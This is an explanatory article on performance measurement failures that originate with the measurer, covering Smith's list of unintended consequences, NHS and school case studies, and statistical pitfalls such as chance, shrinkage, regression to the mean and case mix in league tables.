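# Measurement failures caused by the measurer: misinterpretation, ossification and complacency

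## How performance measurement works and the lists of what goes wrong

Performance measurement means judging how well a person, an organisation or a system does its work from a small set of recorded numbers. Schools publish exam results, police forces publish the share of crimes they solve, and hospitals publish their waiting times. The practice became popular in Western business in the 1980s and then spread to government. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy's *Unintended Behavioural Consequences of Publishing Performance Data* distinguishes it from inspection, where an observer watches the work and forms a judgement. Much of the writing on its failures concerns cheating, but the people who do the measuring can also cause failures when nobody cheats.

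A health authority might see that an outpatient clinic has a higher rate of missed appointments than other clinics and conclude that it is badly run. The clinic's staff may have counted honestly and reported the correct rate, but the conclusion can still be wrong. Goddard and Smith (2001) point out in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* that such a rate may have more to do with the patients a clinic serves than with anything the clinic does. If so, replacing the manager or cutting the budget will not address the cause.

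The health authority in this case is the measurer, meaning whoever chooses a measure, reads it, sets targets on it and keeps it up to date. In a large system, different people may do these jobs. The clinic is the measured, the person, organisation or system whose performance the measure describes. The goal is what the measurer wants, here presumably that patients who need treatment get it and that doctors do not sit idle. Nobody can observe a goal like that directly, so the measurer uses a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for it, such as the missed-appointment rate. A proxy is also called a "measure" or "indicator". Often the measurer also sets a target level, the value that counts as good enough, such as no more than one missed appointment in twenty. A league table needs no target level because it ranks the measured by score, so somebody comes last however small the differences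 are.

The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People who try to change the proxy weaken its relationship to the goal, which is what made it worth tracking. Later writers have divided the law into four types. At the clinic, though, nobody had tried to change the proxy.

### The feedback loop

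In *The NHS Performance Framework*, Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998) describe performance measurement as a loop. They were health economics researchers at the University of York, writing as the British government prepared to shift from competition to performance data in managing the National Health Service (NHS). In their model, someone measures certain aspects of an organisation, analyses the figures in light of its objectives and surroundings, and then acts. The action changes the organisation, and the next round of measurement begins from there.

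At the measurement stage, the measurer has to choose what to measure, because no scheme covers everything. Staff who attend more to what the scheme covers will attend less to the rest. Even when people agree on what matters, the measurer has to decide how to measure it. The NHS tracked waiting for surgery by counting exceptionally long waits, and a different measure would have had different effects on which patients hospitals treated first. The measurer also has to allow for delays, since this year's figures partly reflect care from years ago and leave out the later effects of this year's care. Where several agencies produce an outcome together, somebody has to work out what each contributed. The data come from front-line staff, whose own rewards may depend on what they report. Because treatments and needs change quickly, the measurer has to keep checking that the measures still fit current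 priorities.

The health authority went wrong about its clinic at the analysis stage. Deprivation in the surrounding area can greatly affect a health figure, and no hospital controls it, so the measurer must separate the effect of what those being measured did from the effect of their circumstances. In 1998, Goddard and colleagues thought this kind of analysis was still at an early stage. Simple comparisons can mislead even when the cause is inside the hospital. Goddard and Smith describe a hospital whose patients stay longer than patients in the same specialty elsewhere. The reason may be late ward rounds rather than slow or poor treatment. If doctors make their rounds when it is too late to arrange transport, patients who are fit to go home stay another night. Goddard and Smith advise using an indicator as a "can-opener", a reason to investigate.

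The next step is to act on the figures, and the measurer can attach too little consequence to them or too much. People may ignore figures that have no consequences; Goddard and colleagues found that most schemes seemed to rest on a vague hope that hospitals would "do something" in response. When people's livelihoods depend on the figures, they may put the figures ahead of patients or falsify them. The measurer can also set targets in a way that discourages good performance. Soviet managers typically had to improve on the previous year, so a good year led to a harder target and they had little reason to do well.

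By 2001 the York version of the loop had gained a further step, evaluation, in which the measurer checks how the action affected the health system and adjusts the measures accordingly. This is difficult because the most readily available evidence is usually the measure itself. The British government declared its Patient's Charter, a set of service standards for NHS patients, a success because people were waiting less time for admission, but waiting time was the Charter's own chief measure. Under New York's report cards on heart surgeons, risk-adjusted mortality, the death rate after an allowance for how ill the patients were, fell notably. But Goddard and colleagues cite two critics who argued that the fall might owe more to fuller reporting of patients' risk factors, which makes the same number of deaths look better, than to better surgery. They also note that Massachusetts, which published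 no mortality data, saw a similar improvement. Anyone who looked only at New York's figures could easily have credited publication with a gain that owed little to it.

### Smith's eight consequences and the York addition

Peter Smith, one of the York economists, had been cataloguing the ways this loop fails since the early 1990s. In 1993 he examined how maternity managers responded to a single measure, the perinatal mortality rate, which counts deaths of babies late in pregnancy and soon after birth. He identified seven possible side effects and found compelling evidence for some of them. Managers concentrated on the rate and neglected other aspects of performance. They also thought less about their units' effects on the rest of the health service and about long-term outcomes. There was also some suggestion that doctors had changed their reports of when a death occurred to suit the definition,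 which leaves out the first 28 weeks of pregnancy.

Smith's 1995 paper lists eight unintended consequences of publishing performance data, and later writers borrow this list. The definitions below of tunnel vision, suboptimisation and measure fixation paraphrase Smith's words as van Thiel and Leeuw (2002) quote them in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*. The other five definitions follow the wording that Goddard and Smith credit to the same paper, and all the examples come from Goddard and Smith.

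| Consequence | Definition | Example from the NHS |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Emphasis on what the scheme quantifies, at the cost of what it does not | Waiting lists absorb managers' attention and money |
| Suboptimisation | Managers pursue narrow local objectives to the detriment of the whole organisation | Hospitals shorten stays and leave more work to family doctors and social services |
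| Myopia | Concentration on short-term issues, to the neglect of effects that may take years to reach the figures | Cure takes priority over prevention |
| Measure fixation | Emphasis on the measure of success instead of the objective behind it | Emergency departments hire a "hello" nurse who greets patients within the five-minute target |
| Misrepresentation | Staff deliberately manipulate data, so that the report differs from what they did | Unfavourable patient-satisfaction reports go missing |
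| Misinterpretation | Wrong inferences about performance, because so many influences act on a measure | Readers of a mortality league table overlook how ill each hospital's patients were |
| Gaming | A change of behaviour for strategic advantage | Managers hold back this year to get an easier target next year |
| Ossification | An excessively rigid measurement system paralyses the organisation | A measure of day-case surgery discourages gynaecologists from newer outpatient techniques |

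Misinterpretation can occur even when the figure is accurate, as the clinic example shows. Ossification means both that a measure stays in use after it has stopped fitting the work and that the people under it then stand to lose by working in any other way. Gaming here has a wider sense than Smith's and covers any change in behaviour by the people being measured that gives them an advantage under the measure without serving the goal. The "hello" nurse is gaming in this sense, though on Smith's list she illustrates measure fixation.

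Smith expected most schemes of this kind to fail because they rested on "inadequate models of production and control" (quoted in McGinnes and Muthu Elandy). Their designers assume that whoever is being measured controls the outcome, but a hospital inside a national system often does not.

The list that Goddard and Smith gave NHS managers in 2001 has nine entries, the eight from Smith's 1995 paper plus complacency. Complacency is a lack of ambition to improve that sets in when performance looks adequate compared with that of others. Managers had told the York researchers that they could probably do better but were happy in the middle of the range, where they attracted no attention. In their briefing, Goddard and Smith refer readers to the 1995 paper for definitions and do not mark complacency as new.

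Adding complacency to the list complicated the practical advice. Annual improvement targets work against complacency because last year's result is never good enough, but they also give managers the same reason to hold back that Soviet managers had, since a good result this year raises next year's target. Goddard and Smith suggest countering that by comparing each organisation with similar ones instead of with its own past. Somebody then has to decide which organisations are similar, and a bad choice produces false inferences. The comparison also lets organisations in the middle of the range become complacent again. The briefing acknowledges that a remedy for one problem can aggravate another, and it recommends a mixture of techniques without claiming that any one mixture is right for everyone.

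### The other lists

Bouckaert and Balk published a similar list in 1991, four years before Smith's paper. It described thirteen "diseases" of productivity measurement in government. According to van Thiel and Leeuw, the diseases come from wrong assumptions, measurement errors, and problems with the content, position and number of measures. In Pangloss disease, people doubt that measurement is needed because they assume that government must already be efficient, or somebody would have changed it. Mandelbrot disease is the disorientation that measurement itself can cause. For example, northern Britain seemed to have more fires than other parts of Europe because it had a better statistical technique for counting them. This is the kind of error Smith later called misinterpretation.

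Mannion and Braithwaite (2012), in *Unintended consequences of performance measurement in healthcare*, reviewed the published evidence from the NHS to advise Australia, which was planning national measures of its own. They arrived at twenty consequences under four headings:

- poor measurement: tunnel vision, measurement fixation, ossification and myopia, together with anachronism (figures that arrive too late to help) and quantification privileging (a preference for whatever comes in numbers);
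- badly placed rewards and penalties: complacency, payments that are too high or too low, insensitivity to circumstances, wider inequality and the creation of silos;
- breach of trust: gaming, misinterpretation and misrepresentation, along with bullying, lower morale among staff and a gradual loss of trust;
- politicisation: political grandstanding and the use of measurement as a diversion.

The review names eight of the nine York items, all but suboptimisation. It also credits targets with a dramatic reduction in NHS waiting times, so it is not an argument against measurement as such.

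Li and Evans (2022) give the longest of these lists in *Incentivizing performance in health care*. They reviewed 41 papers and interviewed 147 people who ran, or worked under, the system that a government agency used to oversee cancer and kidney care in Ontario. Their typology has 48 entries, including benefits such as pride in good results, and separates effects on organisations and staff from effects on patients. They call ossification "fossilization" and give the example of a provider who declines a new procedure in order to keep its current score. They also add a second cause of misinterpretation, which is that the reader may not understand how the measure works. Five entries were new or little described before, among them "toxic ambition", the constant pressure to improve after performance has met the target, which is roughly the opposite of complacency. Li and Evans also moved misinterpretation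 from the group with gaming and bullying to the one for poor design or use of performance data, which includes complacency and fossilization.

There is still no single agreed list of failures. *Taxonomizing performance measurement systems' failures*, which draws on more than 250 articles, describes a literature that is growing without converging. Some failures also get more attention than others. Li and Evans cite seventeen works on tunnel vision and sixteen on gaming, but six on fossilization and three each on misinterpretation and complacency. Their Ontario interviews yielded very few examples of the last three.

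Other studies show a similar unevenness. Van Thiel and Leeuw report a British survey of 104 primary head teachers, who mentioned all of Smith's consequences except ossification. Lester, Hannon and Campbell (2011), in *Identifying unintended consequences of quality indicators*, identified four problems from focus groups of family doctors: measure fixation, tunnel vision, misinterpretation and gaming. Goddard and colleagues used only five of Smith's headings to report their own 41 interviews at and around eight hospital organisations, omitting measure fixation, misinterpretation and ossification.

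Interviews and open-ended questions pick up only the failures people have noticed, so the neglected failures are not necessarily rare. A manager who has manipulated a waiting list knows it, and people nearby may know too, but an official who is misreading a death rate usually does not know it, or they would have stopped. People also find it hard to see a problem with a measure that everyone has used for years. In Ontario, 59 of the 147 people interviewed worked for the agency that did the measuring, and they were the least likely to have spotted their own misreadings.

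## How to tell a measurer's failure from a response by the measured

An official who misreads a death rate and a manager who falsifies a waiting list both create a false impression of a hospital, and that impression alone does not show who caused it. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the same error could have occurred if the official had been measuring something with no interest in the result, such as a river.

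Hydrologists estimate a river's flow, the volume of water that passes each second, from its height at a gauge. The river does not change its behavior because it is being measured, but the hydrologists can still get the flow wrong. A high tide downstream raises the water at the gauge even when the flow has not increased. Silt builds up on the bed, so an old conversion from height to flow no longer holds. An official who sees the level well below the flood mark may also stop inspecting the banks.

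A failure belongs to the measurer if it would remain even if the measured were passive, honest and indifferent to the result, as a river is to its gauge. If it would disappear, it is a response by the measured. Passive means that the measured does not change what it does because of the measurement, although it may change for other reasons. Honest means that any records it supplies are true. An indifferent hospital or school would gain nothing from a good figure and lose nothing by a bad one. The table applies this test to complacency and to the eight consequences that *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (Smith, 1995) sets out.

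| Consequence | If the measured were like a river | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Managers would not neglect unmeasured work, but the measurer would still know nothing about it | Splits |
| Suboptimisation | No manager would defend a local target against the interest of the whole | Disappears |
| Myopia | Nobody would put off long-term work to improve this year's figure | Disappears |
| Measure fixation | Nobody would chase the figure, but the measurer could still take it for the goal | Splits |
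| Misrepresentation | All records would be true | Disappears |
| Misinterpretation | Outside influences would act on the figure as before | Remains |
| Gaming | Nobody would seek an advantage | Disappears |
| Ossification | The measure would still go out of date, but it would hold nobody back | Splits |
| Complacency | Managers would have no ambition to lose, but the measurer could still stop looking | Splits |

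Suboptimisation disappears because it needs somebody with a local target to defend. In Smith's example, local office managers resisted new technology for handling welfare benefits because retraining their staff would have endangered their targets for settling claims quickly.

Of the three failures, only misinterpretation is entirely the measurer's. This is partly because Goddard and Smith describe ossification as paralysis and complacency as a lack of ambition, which are both conditions of the measured. But both failures can also occur without any response to the measure. Suppose that gynaecologists ignored the measure of day-case surgery and moved their simplest cases to outpatient clinics. Their day-case rate could then fall because the easiest cases were no longer counted, and a health authority that still relied on the rate would see a decline where care had improved. Similarly, the NHS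 managers who were happy in the middle of the range were responding to measurement by avoiding attention, but a health authority could stop asking questions about a hospital with average surgical survival however the hospital behaved. The surgeons might take the same comfort from the figure, but they would then be measuring themselves.

Sorting failures by intention would give different results. Van Thiel and Leeuw divide performance paradoxes, their term for cases where indicators and performance have drifted apart, into unintended and deliberate ones. One of their unintended cases is employment agencies that are supposed to help the people who most need it but are judged by how many clients they place in jobs. The agencies score best by taking people who would find work easily. Policymakers may not have intended this, but the staff who pass over a difficult client know what they are doing.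 A passive agency would take whoever came in, so by the river test this is a response by the measured.

Any school can respond to being measured, but some schools have less at stake than others. Wiggins and Tymms (2002), in *Dysfunctional Effects of League Tables*, compared primary schools in England, which had league tables, with primary schools in Scotland, which had none. The English schools regarded their indicator systems as significantly more dysfunctional, as one would expect if many of the side effects come from the schools being measured and grow with the stakes. This is a rough check, because Scottish schools were not indifferent to their results, the two school systems differ in other ways, and the evidence is the schools' own opinion.

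### Smith's grouping by cause

Smith also grouped his eight consequences by cause. He used the economist's terms "principal" for the party that wants the work done and "agent" for the party that does it, and he called the measurer the "controller". He attributed some of the earlier consequences to differences between the agent's goals and the principal's, to a gap between objectives and the measurement scheme, or to an inability to measure. He attributed the sixth and seventh to the controller's inability to process performance data, and the eighth to an inability to respond to new circumstances.

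The seventh is gaming and the eighth is ossification. The sixth is probably misinterpretation, because it comes after misrepresentation in Smith's discussion, though a 1997 report on English schools lists the same eight with those two reversed. Smith's explanation of misinterpretation also fits the cause. He argued that the work of public bodies is so complex that even a controller with all the facts may misread them because of bounded rationality, the limit on what anybody can take in and work out.

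Smith's grouping and the river test broadly agree on misinterpretation and ossification but differ on gaming. Smith attributed gaming to a weakness in the controller, whereas under the test it counts as a response by the measured. The difference arises from how controllers set targets.

### Targets set from past results

Suppose a hospital can treat at most 110 patients a year on its budget, it treated 100 last year, and the health authority always asks for one more than the year before. If the hospital treats 101 this year, 102 the next and so on, it will meet its target for ten years. If it treats 110 every year from the start, it will meet the target this year and miss it every year after, because it cannot treat 111. The cautious approach produces the better record, but the hospital treats 45 fewer patients over the ten years. This is the ratchet effect, which also gave Soviet managers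 little reason to do well.

The authority relied on last year's figure because it did not know that the hospital could treat 110. Had it known, it could have asked for 110, and the hospital would have gained nothing by holding back. Smith thought this ignorance hard to cure because it is often difficult to find a benchmark that does not depend on the organisation's own past. In his example of a cost measure for schools, a head who cuts costs this year may face a tougher target next year, and one who fails to cut them can blame circumstances, which the controller will struggle to disprove. He concluded that a school system run in this way may be chronically inefficient. Managers also have the most reason to game their targets when they expect to stay in post for a long time, as they will enjoy the easier targets for longer. Long careers, one of his remedies for myopia, can therefore encourage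 gaming.

The NHS had a ratchet of this kind in its efficiency index, a yearly measure of efficiency gains that sometimes affected the rewards of senior staff. It was the most common example of gaming in Goddard and colleagues' interviews at eight NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. One trust had started near the top of the index and saw little scope for matching its early gains. Its medical director described a plan of "sliding down the table" so that the trust could get credit for improving later. Some trusts had avoided the problem by agreeing with their health authority that the next demand would be lower after an unusually good year. In Goddard and Smith's example from general practice, family doctors prescribe fewer generic drugs in the baseline year than they could, to get a modest target for the following year.

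Schools judged on progress can also hold results down, because a low earlier score makes the later one look better. Fitz-Gibbon (1997), in *The Value Added National Project*, reported on plans for a national measure of "value added", the difference between a pupil's result and the typical result of pupils with the same earlier scores. Many head teachers pointed out that primary schools could mark new pupils severely on arrival, and Fitz-Gibbon thought that secondary schools might sacrifice their results at 14 to show more progress at 16. Her remedy was standard tests under standard conditions. Fitz-Gibbon and Tymms (2002), in *Technical and Ethical Issues in Indicator Systems*, describe a later version of this remedy, in which secondary pupils took a baseline test delivered by tape recording so that the instructions and timing were the same in every school.

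All this gaming disappears under the river test, because a river doesn't save water for a later year, but a ratchet can still lead to misinterpretation. The honest hospital that treats 110 patients from the start still misses its target from the second year on, and a health authority that goes by the target will mark down the best performer it could have. Fitz-Gibbon and Tymms report a similar worry among teachers, that high achievement at one age may make good progress harder to show at the next. A teacher can have that problem without intending to game the measure.

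### Careless records and narrow measures

The NHS Executive, which ran the service nationally, wanted patients' complaints classified in one way, and the health authority that bought services from one of the eight trusts wanted them classified in another. A medical director at the trust thought the second exercise pointless and felt justified in guessing. He shocked his junior colleagues by proposing that "we save ourselves 5 hours and make the figures up".

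Goddard and colleagues report the case under misrepresentation, although the director was not trying to make the trust look better and expected only to save time. The case is awkward for the river test because the test's conditions, indifference and honesty, conflict here. The director was close to indifferent, and his indifference led to the invented figures. Hospital staff, unlike a river, fill in their own returns, and may do so carelessly if the measure doesn't matter to them. The condition of honesty therefore has to include accuracy, so the test assumes that records are true, however tedious they are to keep. Under that assumption there would be no invented figures, so they are a response by the measured. They are not gaming, since nobody sought an advantage under the measure.

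Bad data can also come from people who record with care. Trusts differed in how they distinguished day cases from inpatient stays, so two honest hospitals could return different figures for the same work. That failure remains under the test, and only someone with authority over the definitions can correct it. Fitz-Gibbon gives further examples of what she calls unintentional misrepresentation. Publishing a school's score to several decimal places implies more accuracy than the score has, and treating a grade in one subject as equal to the same grade in another requires evidence that the two are equally hard to get. The pupils and teachers may have done nothing to distort these figures.

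Tunnel vision is hard to classify because a measurer can build it in before anybody responds. The British government reported the percentage of pupils who gained at least five good grades at 16, where a good grade meant C or better, so the figure did not change when a pupil rose from an E to a D. For *What gets measured gets done*, Wilson, Croxson and Atkinson (2004) interviewed 21 secondary head teachers, and 18 named this percentage as the indicator they focused on. Eight admitted to directing resources at pupils on the border between C and D. A school whose teachers were indifferent to the percentage would not do this, but an official who had only that figure would still learn nothing about the pupil who rose from E to D, or about music, sport or anything else outside it. The choice of measure causes that ignorance, and it also gives schools a reason to neglect the same things.

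Adding indicators may move the problem rather than solve it. A health authority finance director told Goddard and colleagues that there were already too many indicators, that nobody could do well on all of them, and that people would waste time trying to find out which was the "real" one.

### Origin, enabling condition and responsibility

These cases are easier to describe if we separate the failure's origin (whose act or omission starts it), its enabling condition (what has to be in place for that act to do harm) and responsibility (who could reasonably have prevented it). With the ratchet, the failure originates in a manager's decision to hold back, and the rule for setting targets is the enabling condition. A measurer who knows about the effect and keeps the rule shares the responsibility. The invented complaint figures originated in the medical director's guess, and the duplicate paperwork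 made guessing attractive. He was still responsible for the guess, though a single classification would have removed the temptation. With narrow exam measures, the failure instead originates in the measurer's choice, which leads schools to neglect certain pupils because they pay attention to their results.

The river test sorts failures by where they originate. Sorting them by responsibility would work poorly, because a determined critic can trace almost any failure back to the people who designed the scheme. Franco-Santos and Otley (2018), in *Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems*, come close to doing this. Their review found that the most prominent side effects of systems built on monitoring and incentives were gaming, manipulation of information, selective attention, an illusion of control, and changed relationships. They argue that such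 effects are likely when designers, through ignorance, error, short-term concerns or ideology, base a system on false assumptions about how people behave and how uncertain outcomes are. They may well be right about who should have known better, but their argument groups the manager who falsifies a waiting list with the official who misreads an honest one. These failures need different remedies, because an audit of the list may catch the falsification but would not reveal the misreading.

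One failure can also lead to another. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy observe that an organisation may rationally start to manipulate its figures if its place in a league table depends on differences that are insignificant or outside its control. The manipulation is a response to the measurer's misinterpretation, so the test has to be applied to each step separately.

It also has to be applied to one relationship at a time, since the same body can be the measurer in one and the measured in another. An English health authority judged its local hospitals and answered to the NHS Executive. One authority's finance director admitted to Goddard and colleagues that the authority had colluded with the local trust to misrepresent efficiency figures, because it could gain resources only by showing increases in care that had not taken place. This was a response by the measured, even though the authority was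 the hospital's measurer, because the Executive was judging the authority.

### Who can see a measurer's failure

Most of this evidence comes from people whose own work was being measured, which raises the question of what they could see. Fitz-Gibbon conducted the survey of head teachers in which nobody mentioned ossification. The 104 primary heads whom van Thiel and Leeuw count took part along with 389 secondary heads, and the response rate was about 40 per cent in each group. The primary heads, all from the county of Avon, had just received value-added data on their own schools, while the secondary heads looked at realistic figures that did not describe their schools.

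The heads did raise misinterpretation. One warned that value-added results might be too subtle for most people and could lower confidence in schools; another thought comparisons fair only between schools with similar intakes. Heads are well placed to see this danger, because they suffer when others misread their results. They also have a motive to allege it, since a head whose school has poor results would prefer them to have been misunderstood. Interviews with the measured could therefore overcount misinterpretation as easily as undercount it. These heads were less likely to volunteer that they themselves misread figures about their staff and pupils, although one did write that value-added data show when teachers are complacent with bright or advantaged children.

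A simple explanation for the heads' silence on ossification is that they were answering questions about a scheme still on trial, and a measure can hardly outlive its usefulness before it has come into general use. Fitz-Gibbon does not report how many heads raised each item, so the difference between a consequence that appears in her findings and one that does not could be a single comment. People who have lived with a measure for years may be more ready to complain about it. One head interviewed by Wilson and colleagues called the five-grade percentage "the silliest measure anybody ever came up with", and thought it too firmly established in the public mind to shift.

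The 1998 study of NHS trusts interviewed measurers as well as hospital staff. Goddard and colleagues asked two regional offices of the NHS Executive to nominate four district general hospitals each, covering a wide range of performance. At every trust they sought interviews with the chief executive, the medical director, a nurse manager and a junior doctor. They completed 31 of these, because one junior doctor did not turn up. They also held ten interviews with finance directors at the local health authorities and staff at the regional offices. About a quarter of the interviews were therefore with people who judged hospitals, but neither misinterpretation nor ossification appears in the study's headings.

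The choice of headings accounts for some of the gap. One health authority finance director said of hospital costs that there were "clouds and clouds of smokescreens around the differences", so nobody could simply tell one trust that it was twice as expensive as another. This warning against misinterpretation appears under misrepresentation. The "hello" nurses appear under tunnel vision instead of measure fixation. The study also had a different main purpose, which was to find out what kinds of information, including informal knowledge, people used to judge trusts. Regional staff with such knowledge could avoid some errors. They were not alarmed by certain trusts' poor financial figures because they knew a longer-term plan was in place.

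Interviews plausibly undercount ossification and complacency, partly because few people will describe themselves as complacent, but neither study can show this. These failures may also have been uncommon in the places studied. Checking a measurer's conclusion against other records of the same work would provide better evidence. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe such a check on the Dutch police, whose share of solved crimes was falling. Researchers compared that share with the numbers of offenders arrested, prosecuted and punished, and found that all three numbers had risen.

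## Misreading chance and circumstance as performance

A hospital's death rate depends on how well its staff treat their patients, but also on how ill the patients were when they arrived, and on luck. In simplified form:

observed figure = performance + circumstances + chance

The measurer sees only the combined effect of performance, circumstances and chance. Misinterpretation, as Goddard and Smith call it, amounts to mistaking a difference in circumstances or chance for a difference in performance.

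### Chance

Suppose that twenty hospitals each treat 200 patients a year for the same condition, and that every patient at every hospital has a 5% chance of dying. A hospital will have ten deaths on average, but most will not have exactly ten in a given year. The usual size of the scatter is the standard error, which for a rate p among n patients is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. In a group of twenty, the luckiest and unluckiest members typically fall a little under two standard errors from the average. A league table of these hospitals will therefore run from about 2% to about 8%, or from four deaths to sixteen. A newspaper could truthfully report that patients at the bottom hospital died four times as often as patients at the top one, even though it made no difference which hospital they went to.

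Chance matters more in small organisations, because the standard error halves only when the number of people measured quadruples. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) examined this problem in American schools, which nearly every state had begun to judge by test scores. The median elementary school had only 69 pupils in a grade. Differences between schools accounted for 10 to 15% of the variation in pupils' scores, so a few gifted or disruptive children could change a grade's average considerably. For a school of that size, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated to contain the true value 95 times in 100) ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools.

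Each year from 1997, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most since the previous spring. Over four years the smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest tenth, although average gains did not differ significantly by size. All but one of the elementary schools that did badly enough for the state to send assistance teams were also among the smallest 40%. An official could therefore have concluded that small schools teach better or worse, depending on whether they studied only the winners or only the failures.

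Under some rules, chance consistently puts the same schools at a disadvantage. California gave awards only to schools that met an improvement target both overall and for each sizeable ethnic or low-income group. Kane and Staiger compare this to making a school toss a coin for every group and win only if all the coins land heads. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, racially mixed schools were about half as likely to win as homogeneous ones, even though their scores had risen slightly more (36.0 points against 33.4).

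### Reliability and shrinkage

Real hospitals do differ, so the measurer needs to know how much of the spread in a league table comes from those differences and how much from luck. Reliability is the share that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance of the true rates ÷ (variance of the true rates + variance due to chance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The twenty identical hospitals had no true variance, so their league table had a reliability of zero. Suppose now that true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, which puts about two thirds of hospitals between 4% and 6%. The variance due to chance is the standard error squared, about 2.4, so

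reliability = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.4) ≈ 0.30.

About 30% of the variation in this table reflects the hospitals and the other 70% is luck.

What should the measurer make of a hospital that reports 8%? It may be very poor, or it may be ordinary and have had a bad year, and there are far more ordinary hospitals than very poor ones. On average only 30% of its distance from the mean is real, so the best estimate of its true rate is

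5 + 0.30 × (8 − 5) ≈ 5.9%.

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls every result towards the average. The 5.9% is still a rough estimate. If true rates and luck both follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the hospital's true rate lies between about 4.2% and 7.5%. With 2,000 patients in each hospital instead of 200, reliability would be 0.81, and a reported rate of 8% would imply a true rate of about 7.4%.

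To use shrinkage, the measurer needs the variance of the true rates, which nobody can observe. The measurer usually estimates it by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the reported rates. If the reported rates have a variance of 3.4 and chance should account for 2.4, the estimate is 1.0. With only twenty hospitals, this estimate is very rough, and chance could easily put it near zero or near two.

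Kane and Staiger (2001), in *Improving School Accountability Measures*, applied to schools a form of shrinkage that also draws on earlier years' results. The method gives past results more weight when a single year's results are unreliable and when schools' real quality changes slowly. They then used it to predict which schools would do well one or two years later. Their forecast accounted for more than twice as much of the variation as a forecast from one year's scores. A simple average of several years' scores achieved more than half of this gain in most cases, so a measurer without a statistician can still get much of the benefit.

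### Ranking fertility clinics

Ranks can be much less certain than the rates behind them, because a small change in a rate can move an organisation past many others with similar rates. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, measured this uncertainty for 52 British clinics. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses the clinics, had published each clinic's live birth rate per treatment started, adjusted for factors such as patients' age and cause of infertility. The figures covered 25,730 treatments in the year to March 1995, and the adjusted rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%.

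Marshall and Spiegelhalter used a computer simulation to find the margin of error on a clinic's rank. The computer drew a plausible true rate for every clinic from a bell curve centred on its reported rate, with a wider curve where the rate was less certain. It then ranked the clinics on these rates and repeated the process 10,000 times. Marshall and Spiegelhalter illustrate the method with three imaginary clinics that report success rates of 4%, 5% and 6%. The clinic at 6% comes top in only 70% of the draws, and the one at 4% comes top in 9%.

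The real clinics did differ, and for 18 the confidence interval excluded the national average of 14%, with eight below it and ten above. But Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only one clinic, King's College Hospital, in the bottom quarter. Its rate was 8.6% from 1,453 treatments; several clinics had lower rates, but from fewer treatments. Southmead General had the sixth-highest rate, 21.5%, but from only 82 treatments, so they could not be confident that it belonged even in the top half. Bourne Hall ranked 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 15th to 36th.

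A year earlier the *BMJ* had identified the BUPA Hospital in Norwich as the worst performer. The hospital had started only 22 treatments, none of which led to a live birth. A clinic with a true success rate of 14% would have such a year about one time in 28, so this result would not be very surprising in a table of about fifty clinics if several were that small.

Changes between years were also easy to misread. Of 47 clinics with figures for two successive years, only five had changed significantly, three for the worse and two for the better. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places because its figure fell by 4.2 points, which was within the range of chance. Still, the two years' rankings had a correlation of 0.65, so the order was far from random.

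Marshall and Spiegelhalter also tried a multilevel model, which shrinks the estimates by treating each clinic's true rate as one draw from a wider population. It made little difference because most clinics had treated hundreds of patients, so their rates were already fairly reliable. The ranks were still unreliable because too many of the rates were close together. They took the multilevel approach from *League tables and their limitations*, a 1996 paper by Spiegelhalter and the statistician Harvey Goldstein. Goldstein (2014) reviews later versions for comparing schools.

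### Regression to the mean

The hospital that reported 8%, with a true rate of about 5.9%, should expect to report about 5.9% next year if nothing about it changes. Less extreme results tend to follow extreme ones, which is called regression to the mean, because the luck that helped make a result extreme does not usually repeat. Some writers on Goodhart's law count a form of regression to the mean among the law's four types.

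Suppose the health authority sends advisers to its worst hospital each year. The death rate there will usually fall by about two points, so the advisers will seem to have succeeded whatever they did. The best hospital will usually get worse after the authority praises it. If the authority took these figures at face value, it would conclude that criticism works and praise does harm.

Kane and Staiger used regression to the mean to estimate how much of the yearly change in a school's scores is luck. If scores were pure luck, a lucky second year would raise the change from the first year and lower the change to the third by the same amount, so the covariance of the two changes would be minus the variance of one year's luck. Each change would contain two years' luck and so have twice that variance, which gives a correlation of −0.5. If every change were permanent, one year's change would not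 help predict the next, and the correlation would be zero. The correlation for fourth-grade maths scores in North Carolina was −0.37, which is 74% of −0.5, so they estimated that 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary.

Readers of school results rarely make this allowance. In November 1999 Provincetown showed the greatest improvement in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* ran a long article on how the town had changed its teaching. Just 22 pupils had taken the test, a number that appeared only in the detailed table of results.

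Legislators nearly wrote the same mistake into federal law. In 2001 the House and the Senate each passed a version of the No Child Left Behind Act that would have penalised schools unless their reading and maths scores rose every year. In North Carolina, whose progress many other states envied, fewer than 2% of schools had achieved this five years in a row. A conference committee rewrote the rule after an analysis suggested that almost every school in the country would have failed at least once in five years.

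### Case mix

Case mix means the kinds of patients a hospital treats, by age, severity of illness and anything else that affects their chances of survival. Suppose low-risk patients die 2% of the time and high-risk patients 10% of the time at any hospital. A hospital with 150 low-risk and 50 high-risk patients will average eight deaths, a rate of 4%. A hospital with 50 low-risk and 150 high-risk patients will average sixteen, a rate of 8%. The second hospital could treat both groups somewhat better than the first and still have the higher rate. More data will not help, because differences in case mix do not average out as chance does, so a very large hospital's death rate can be precise but misleading.

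The standard remedy is risk adjustment. The measurer estimates each patient's risk from the records of all hospitals, adds up the risks at each hospital to get its expected number of deaths, and compares that with the actual number. In the example, both hospitals match their expected numbers, so they would get the same adjusted rate. But the measurer can adjust only for what the records contain. Marshall and Spiegelhalter note that Robert Winston criticised the fertility clinics' figures, saying they did not adjust enough for risk.

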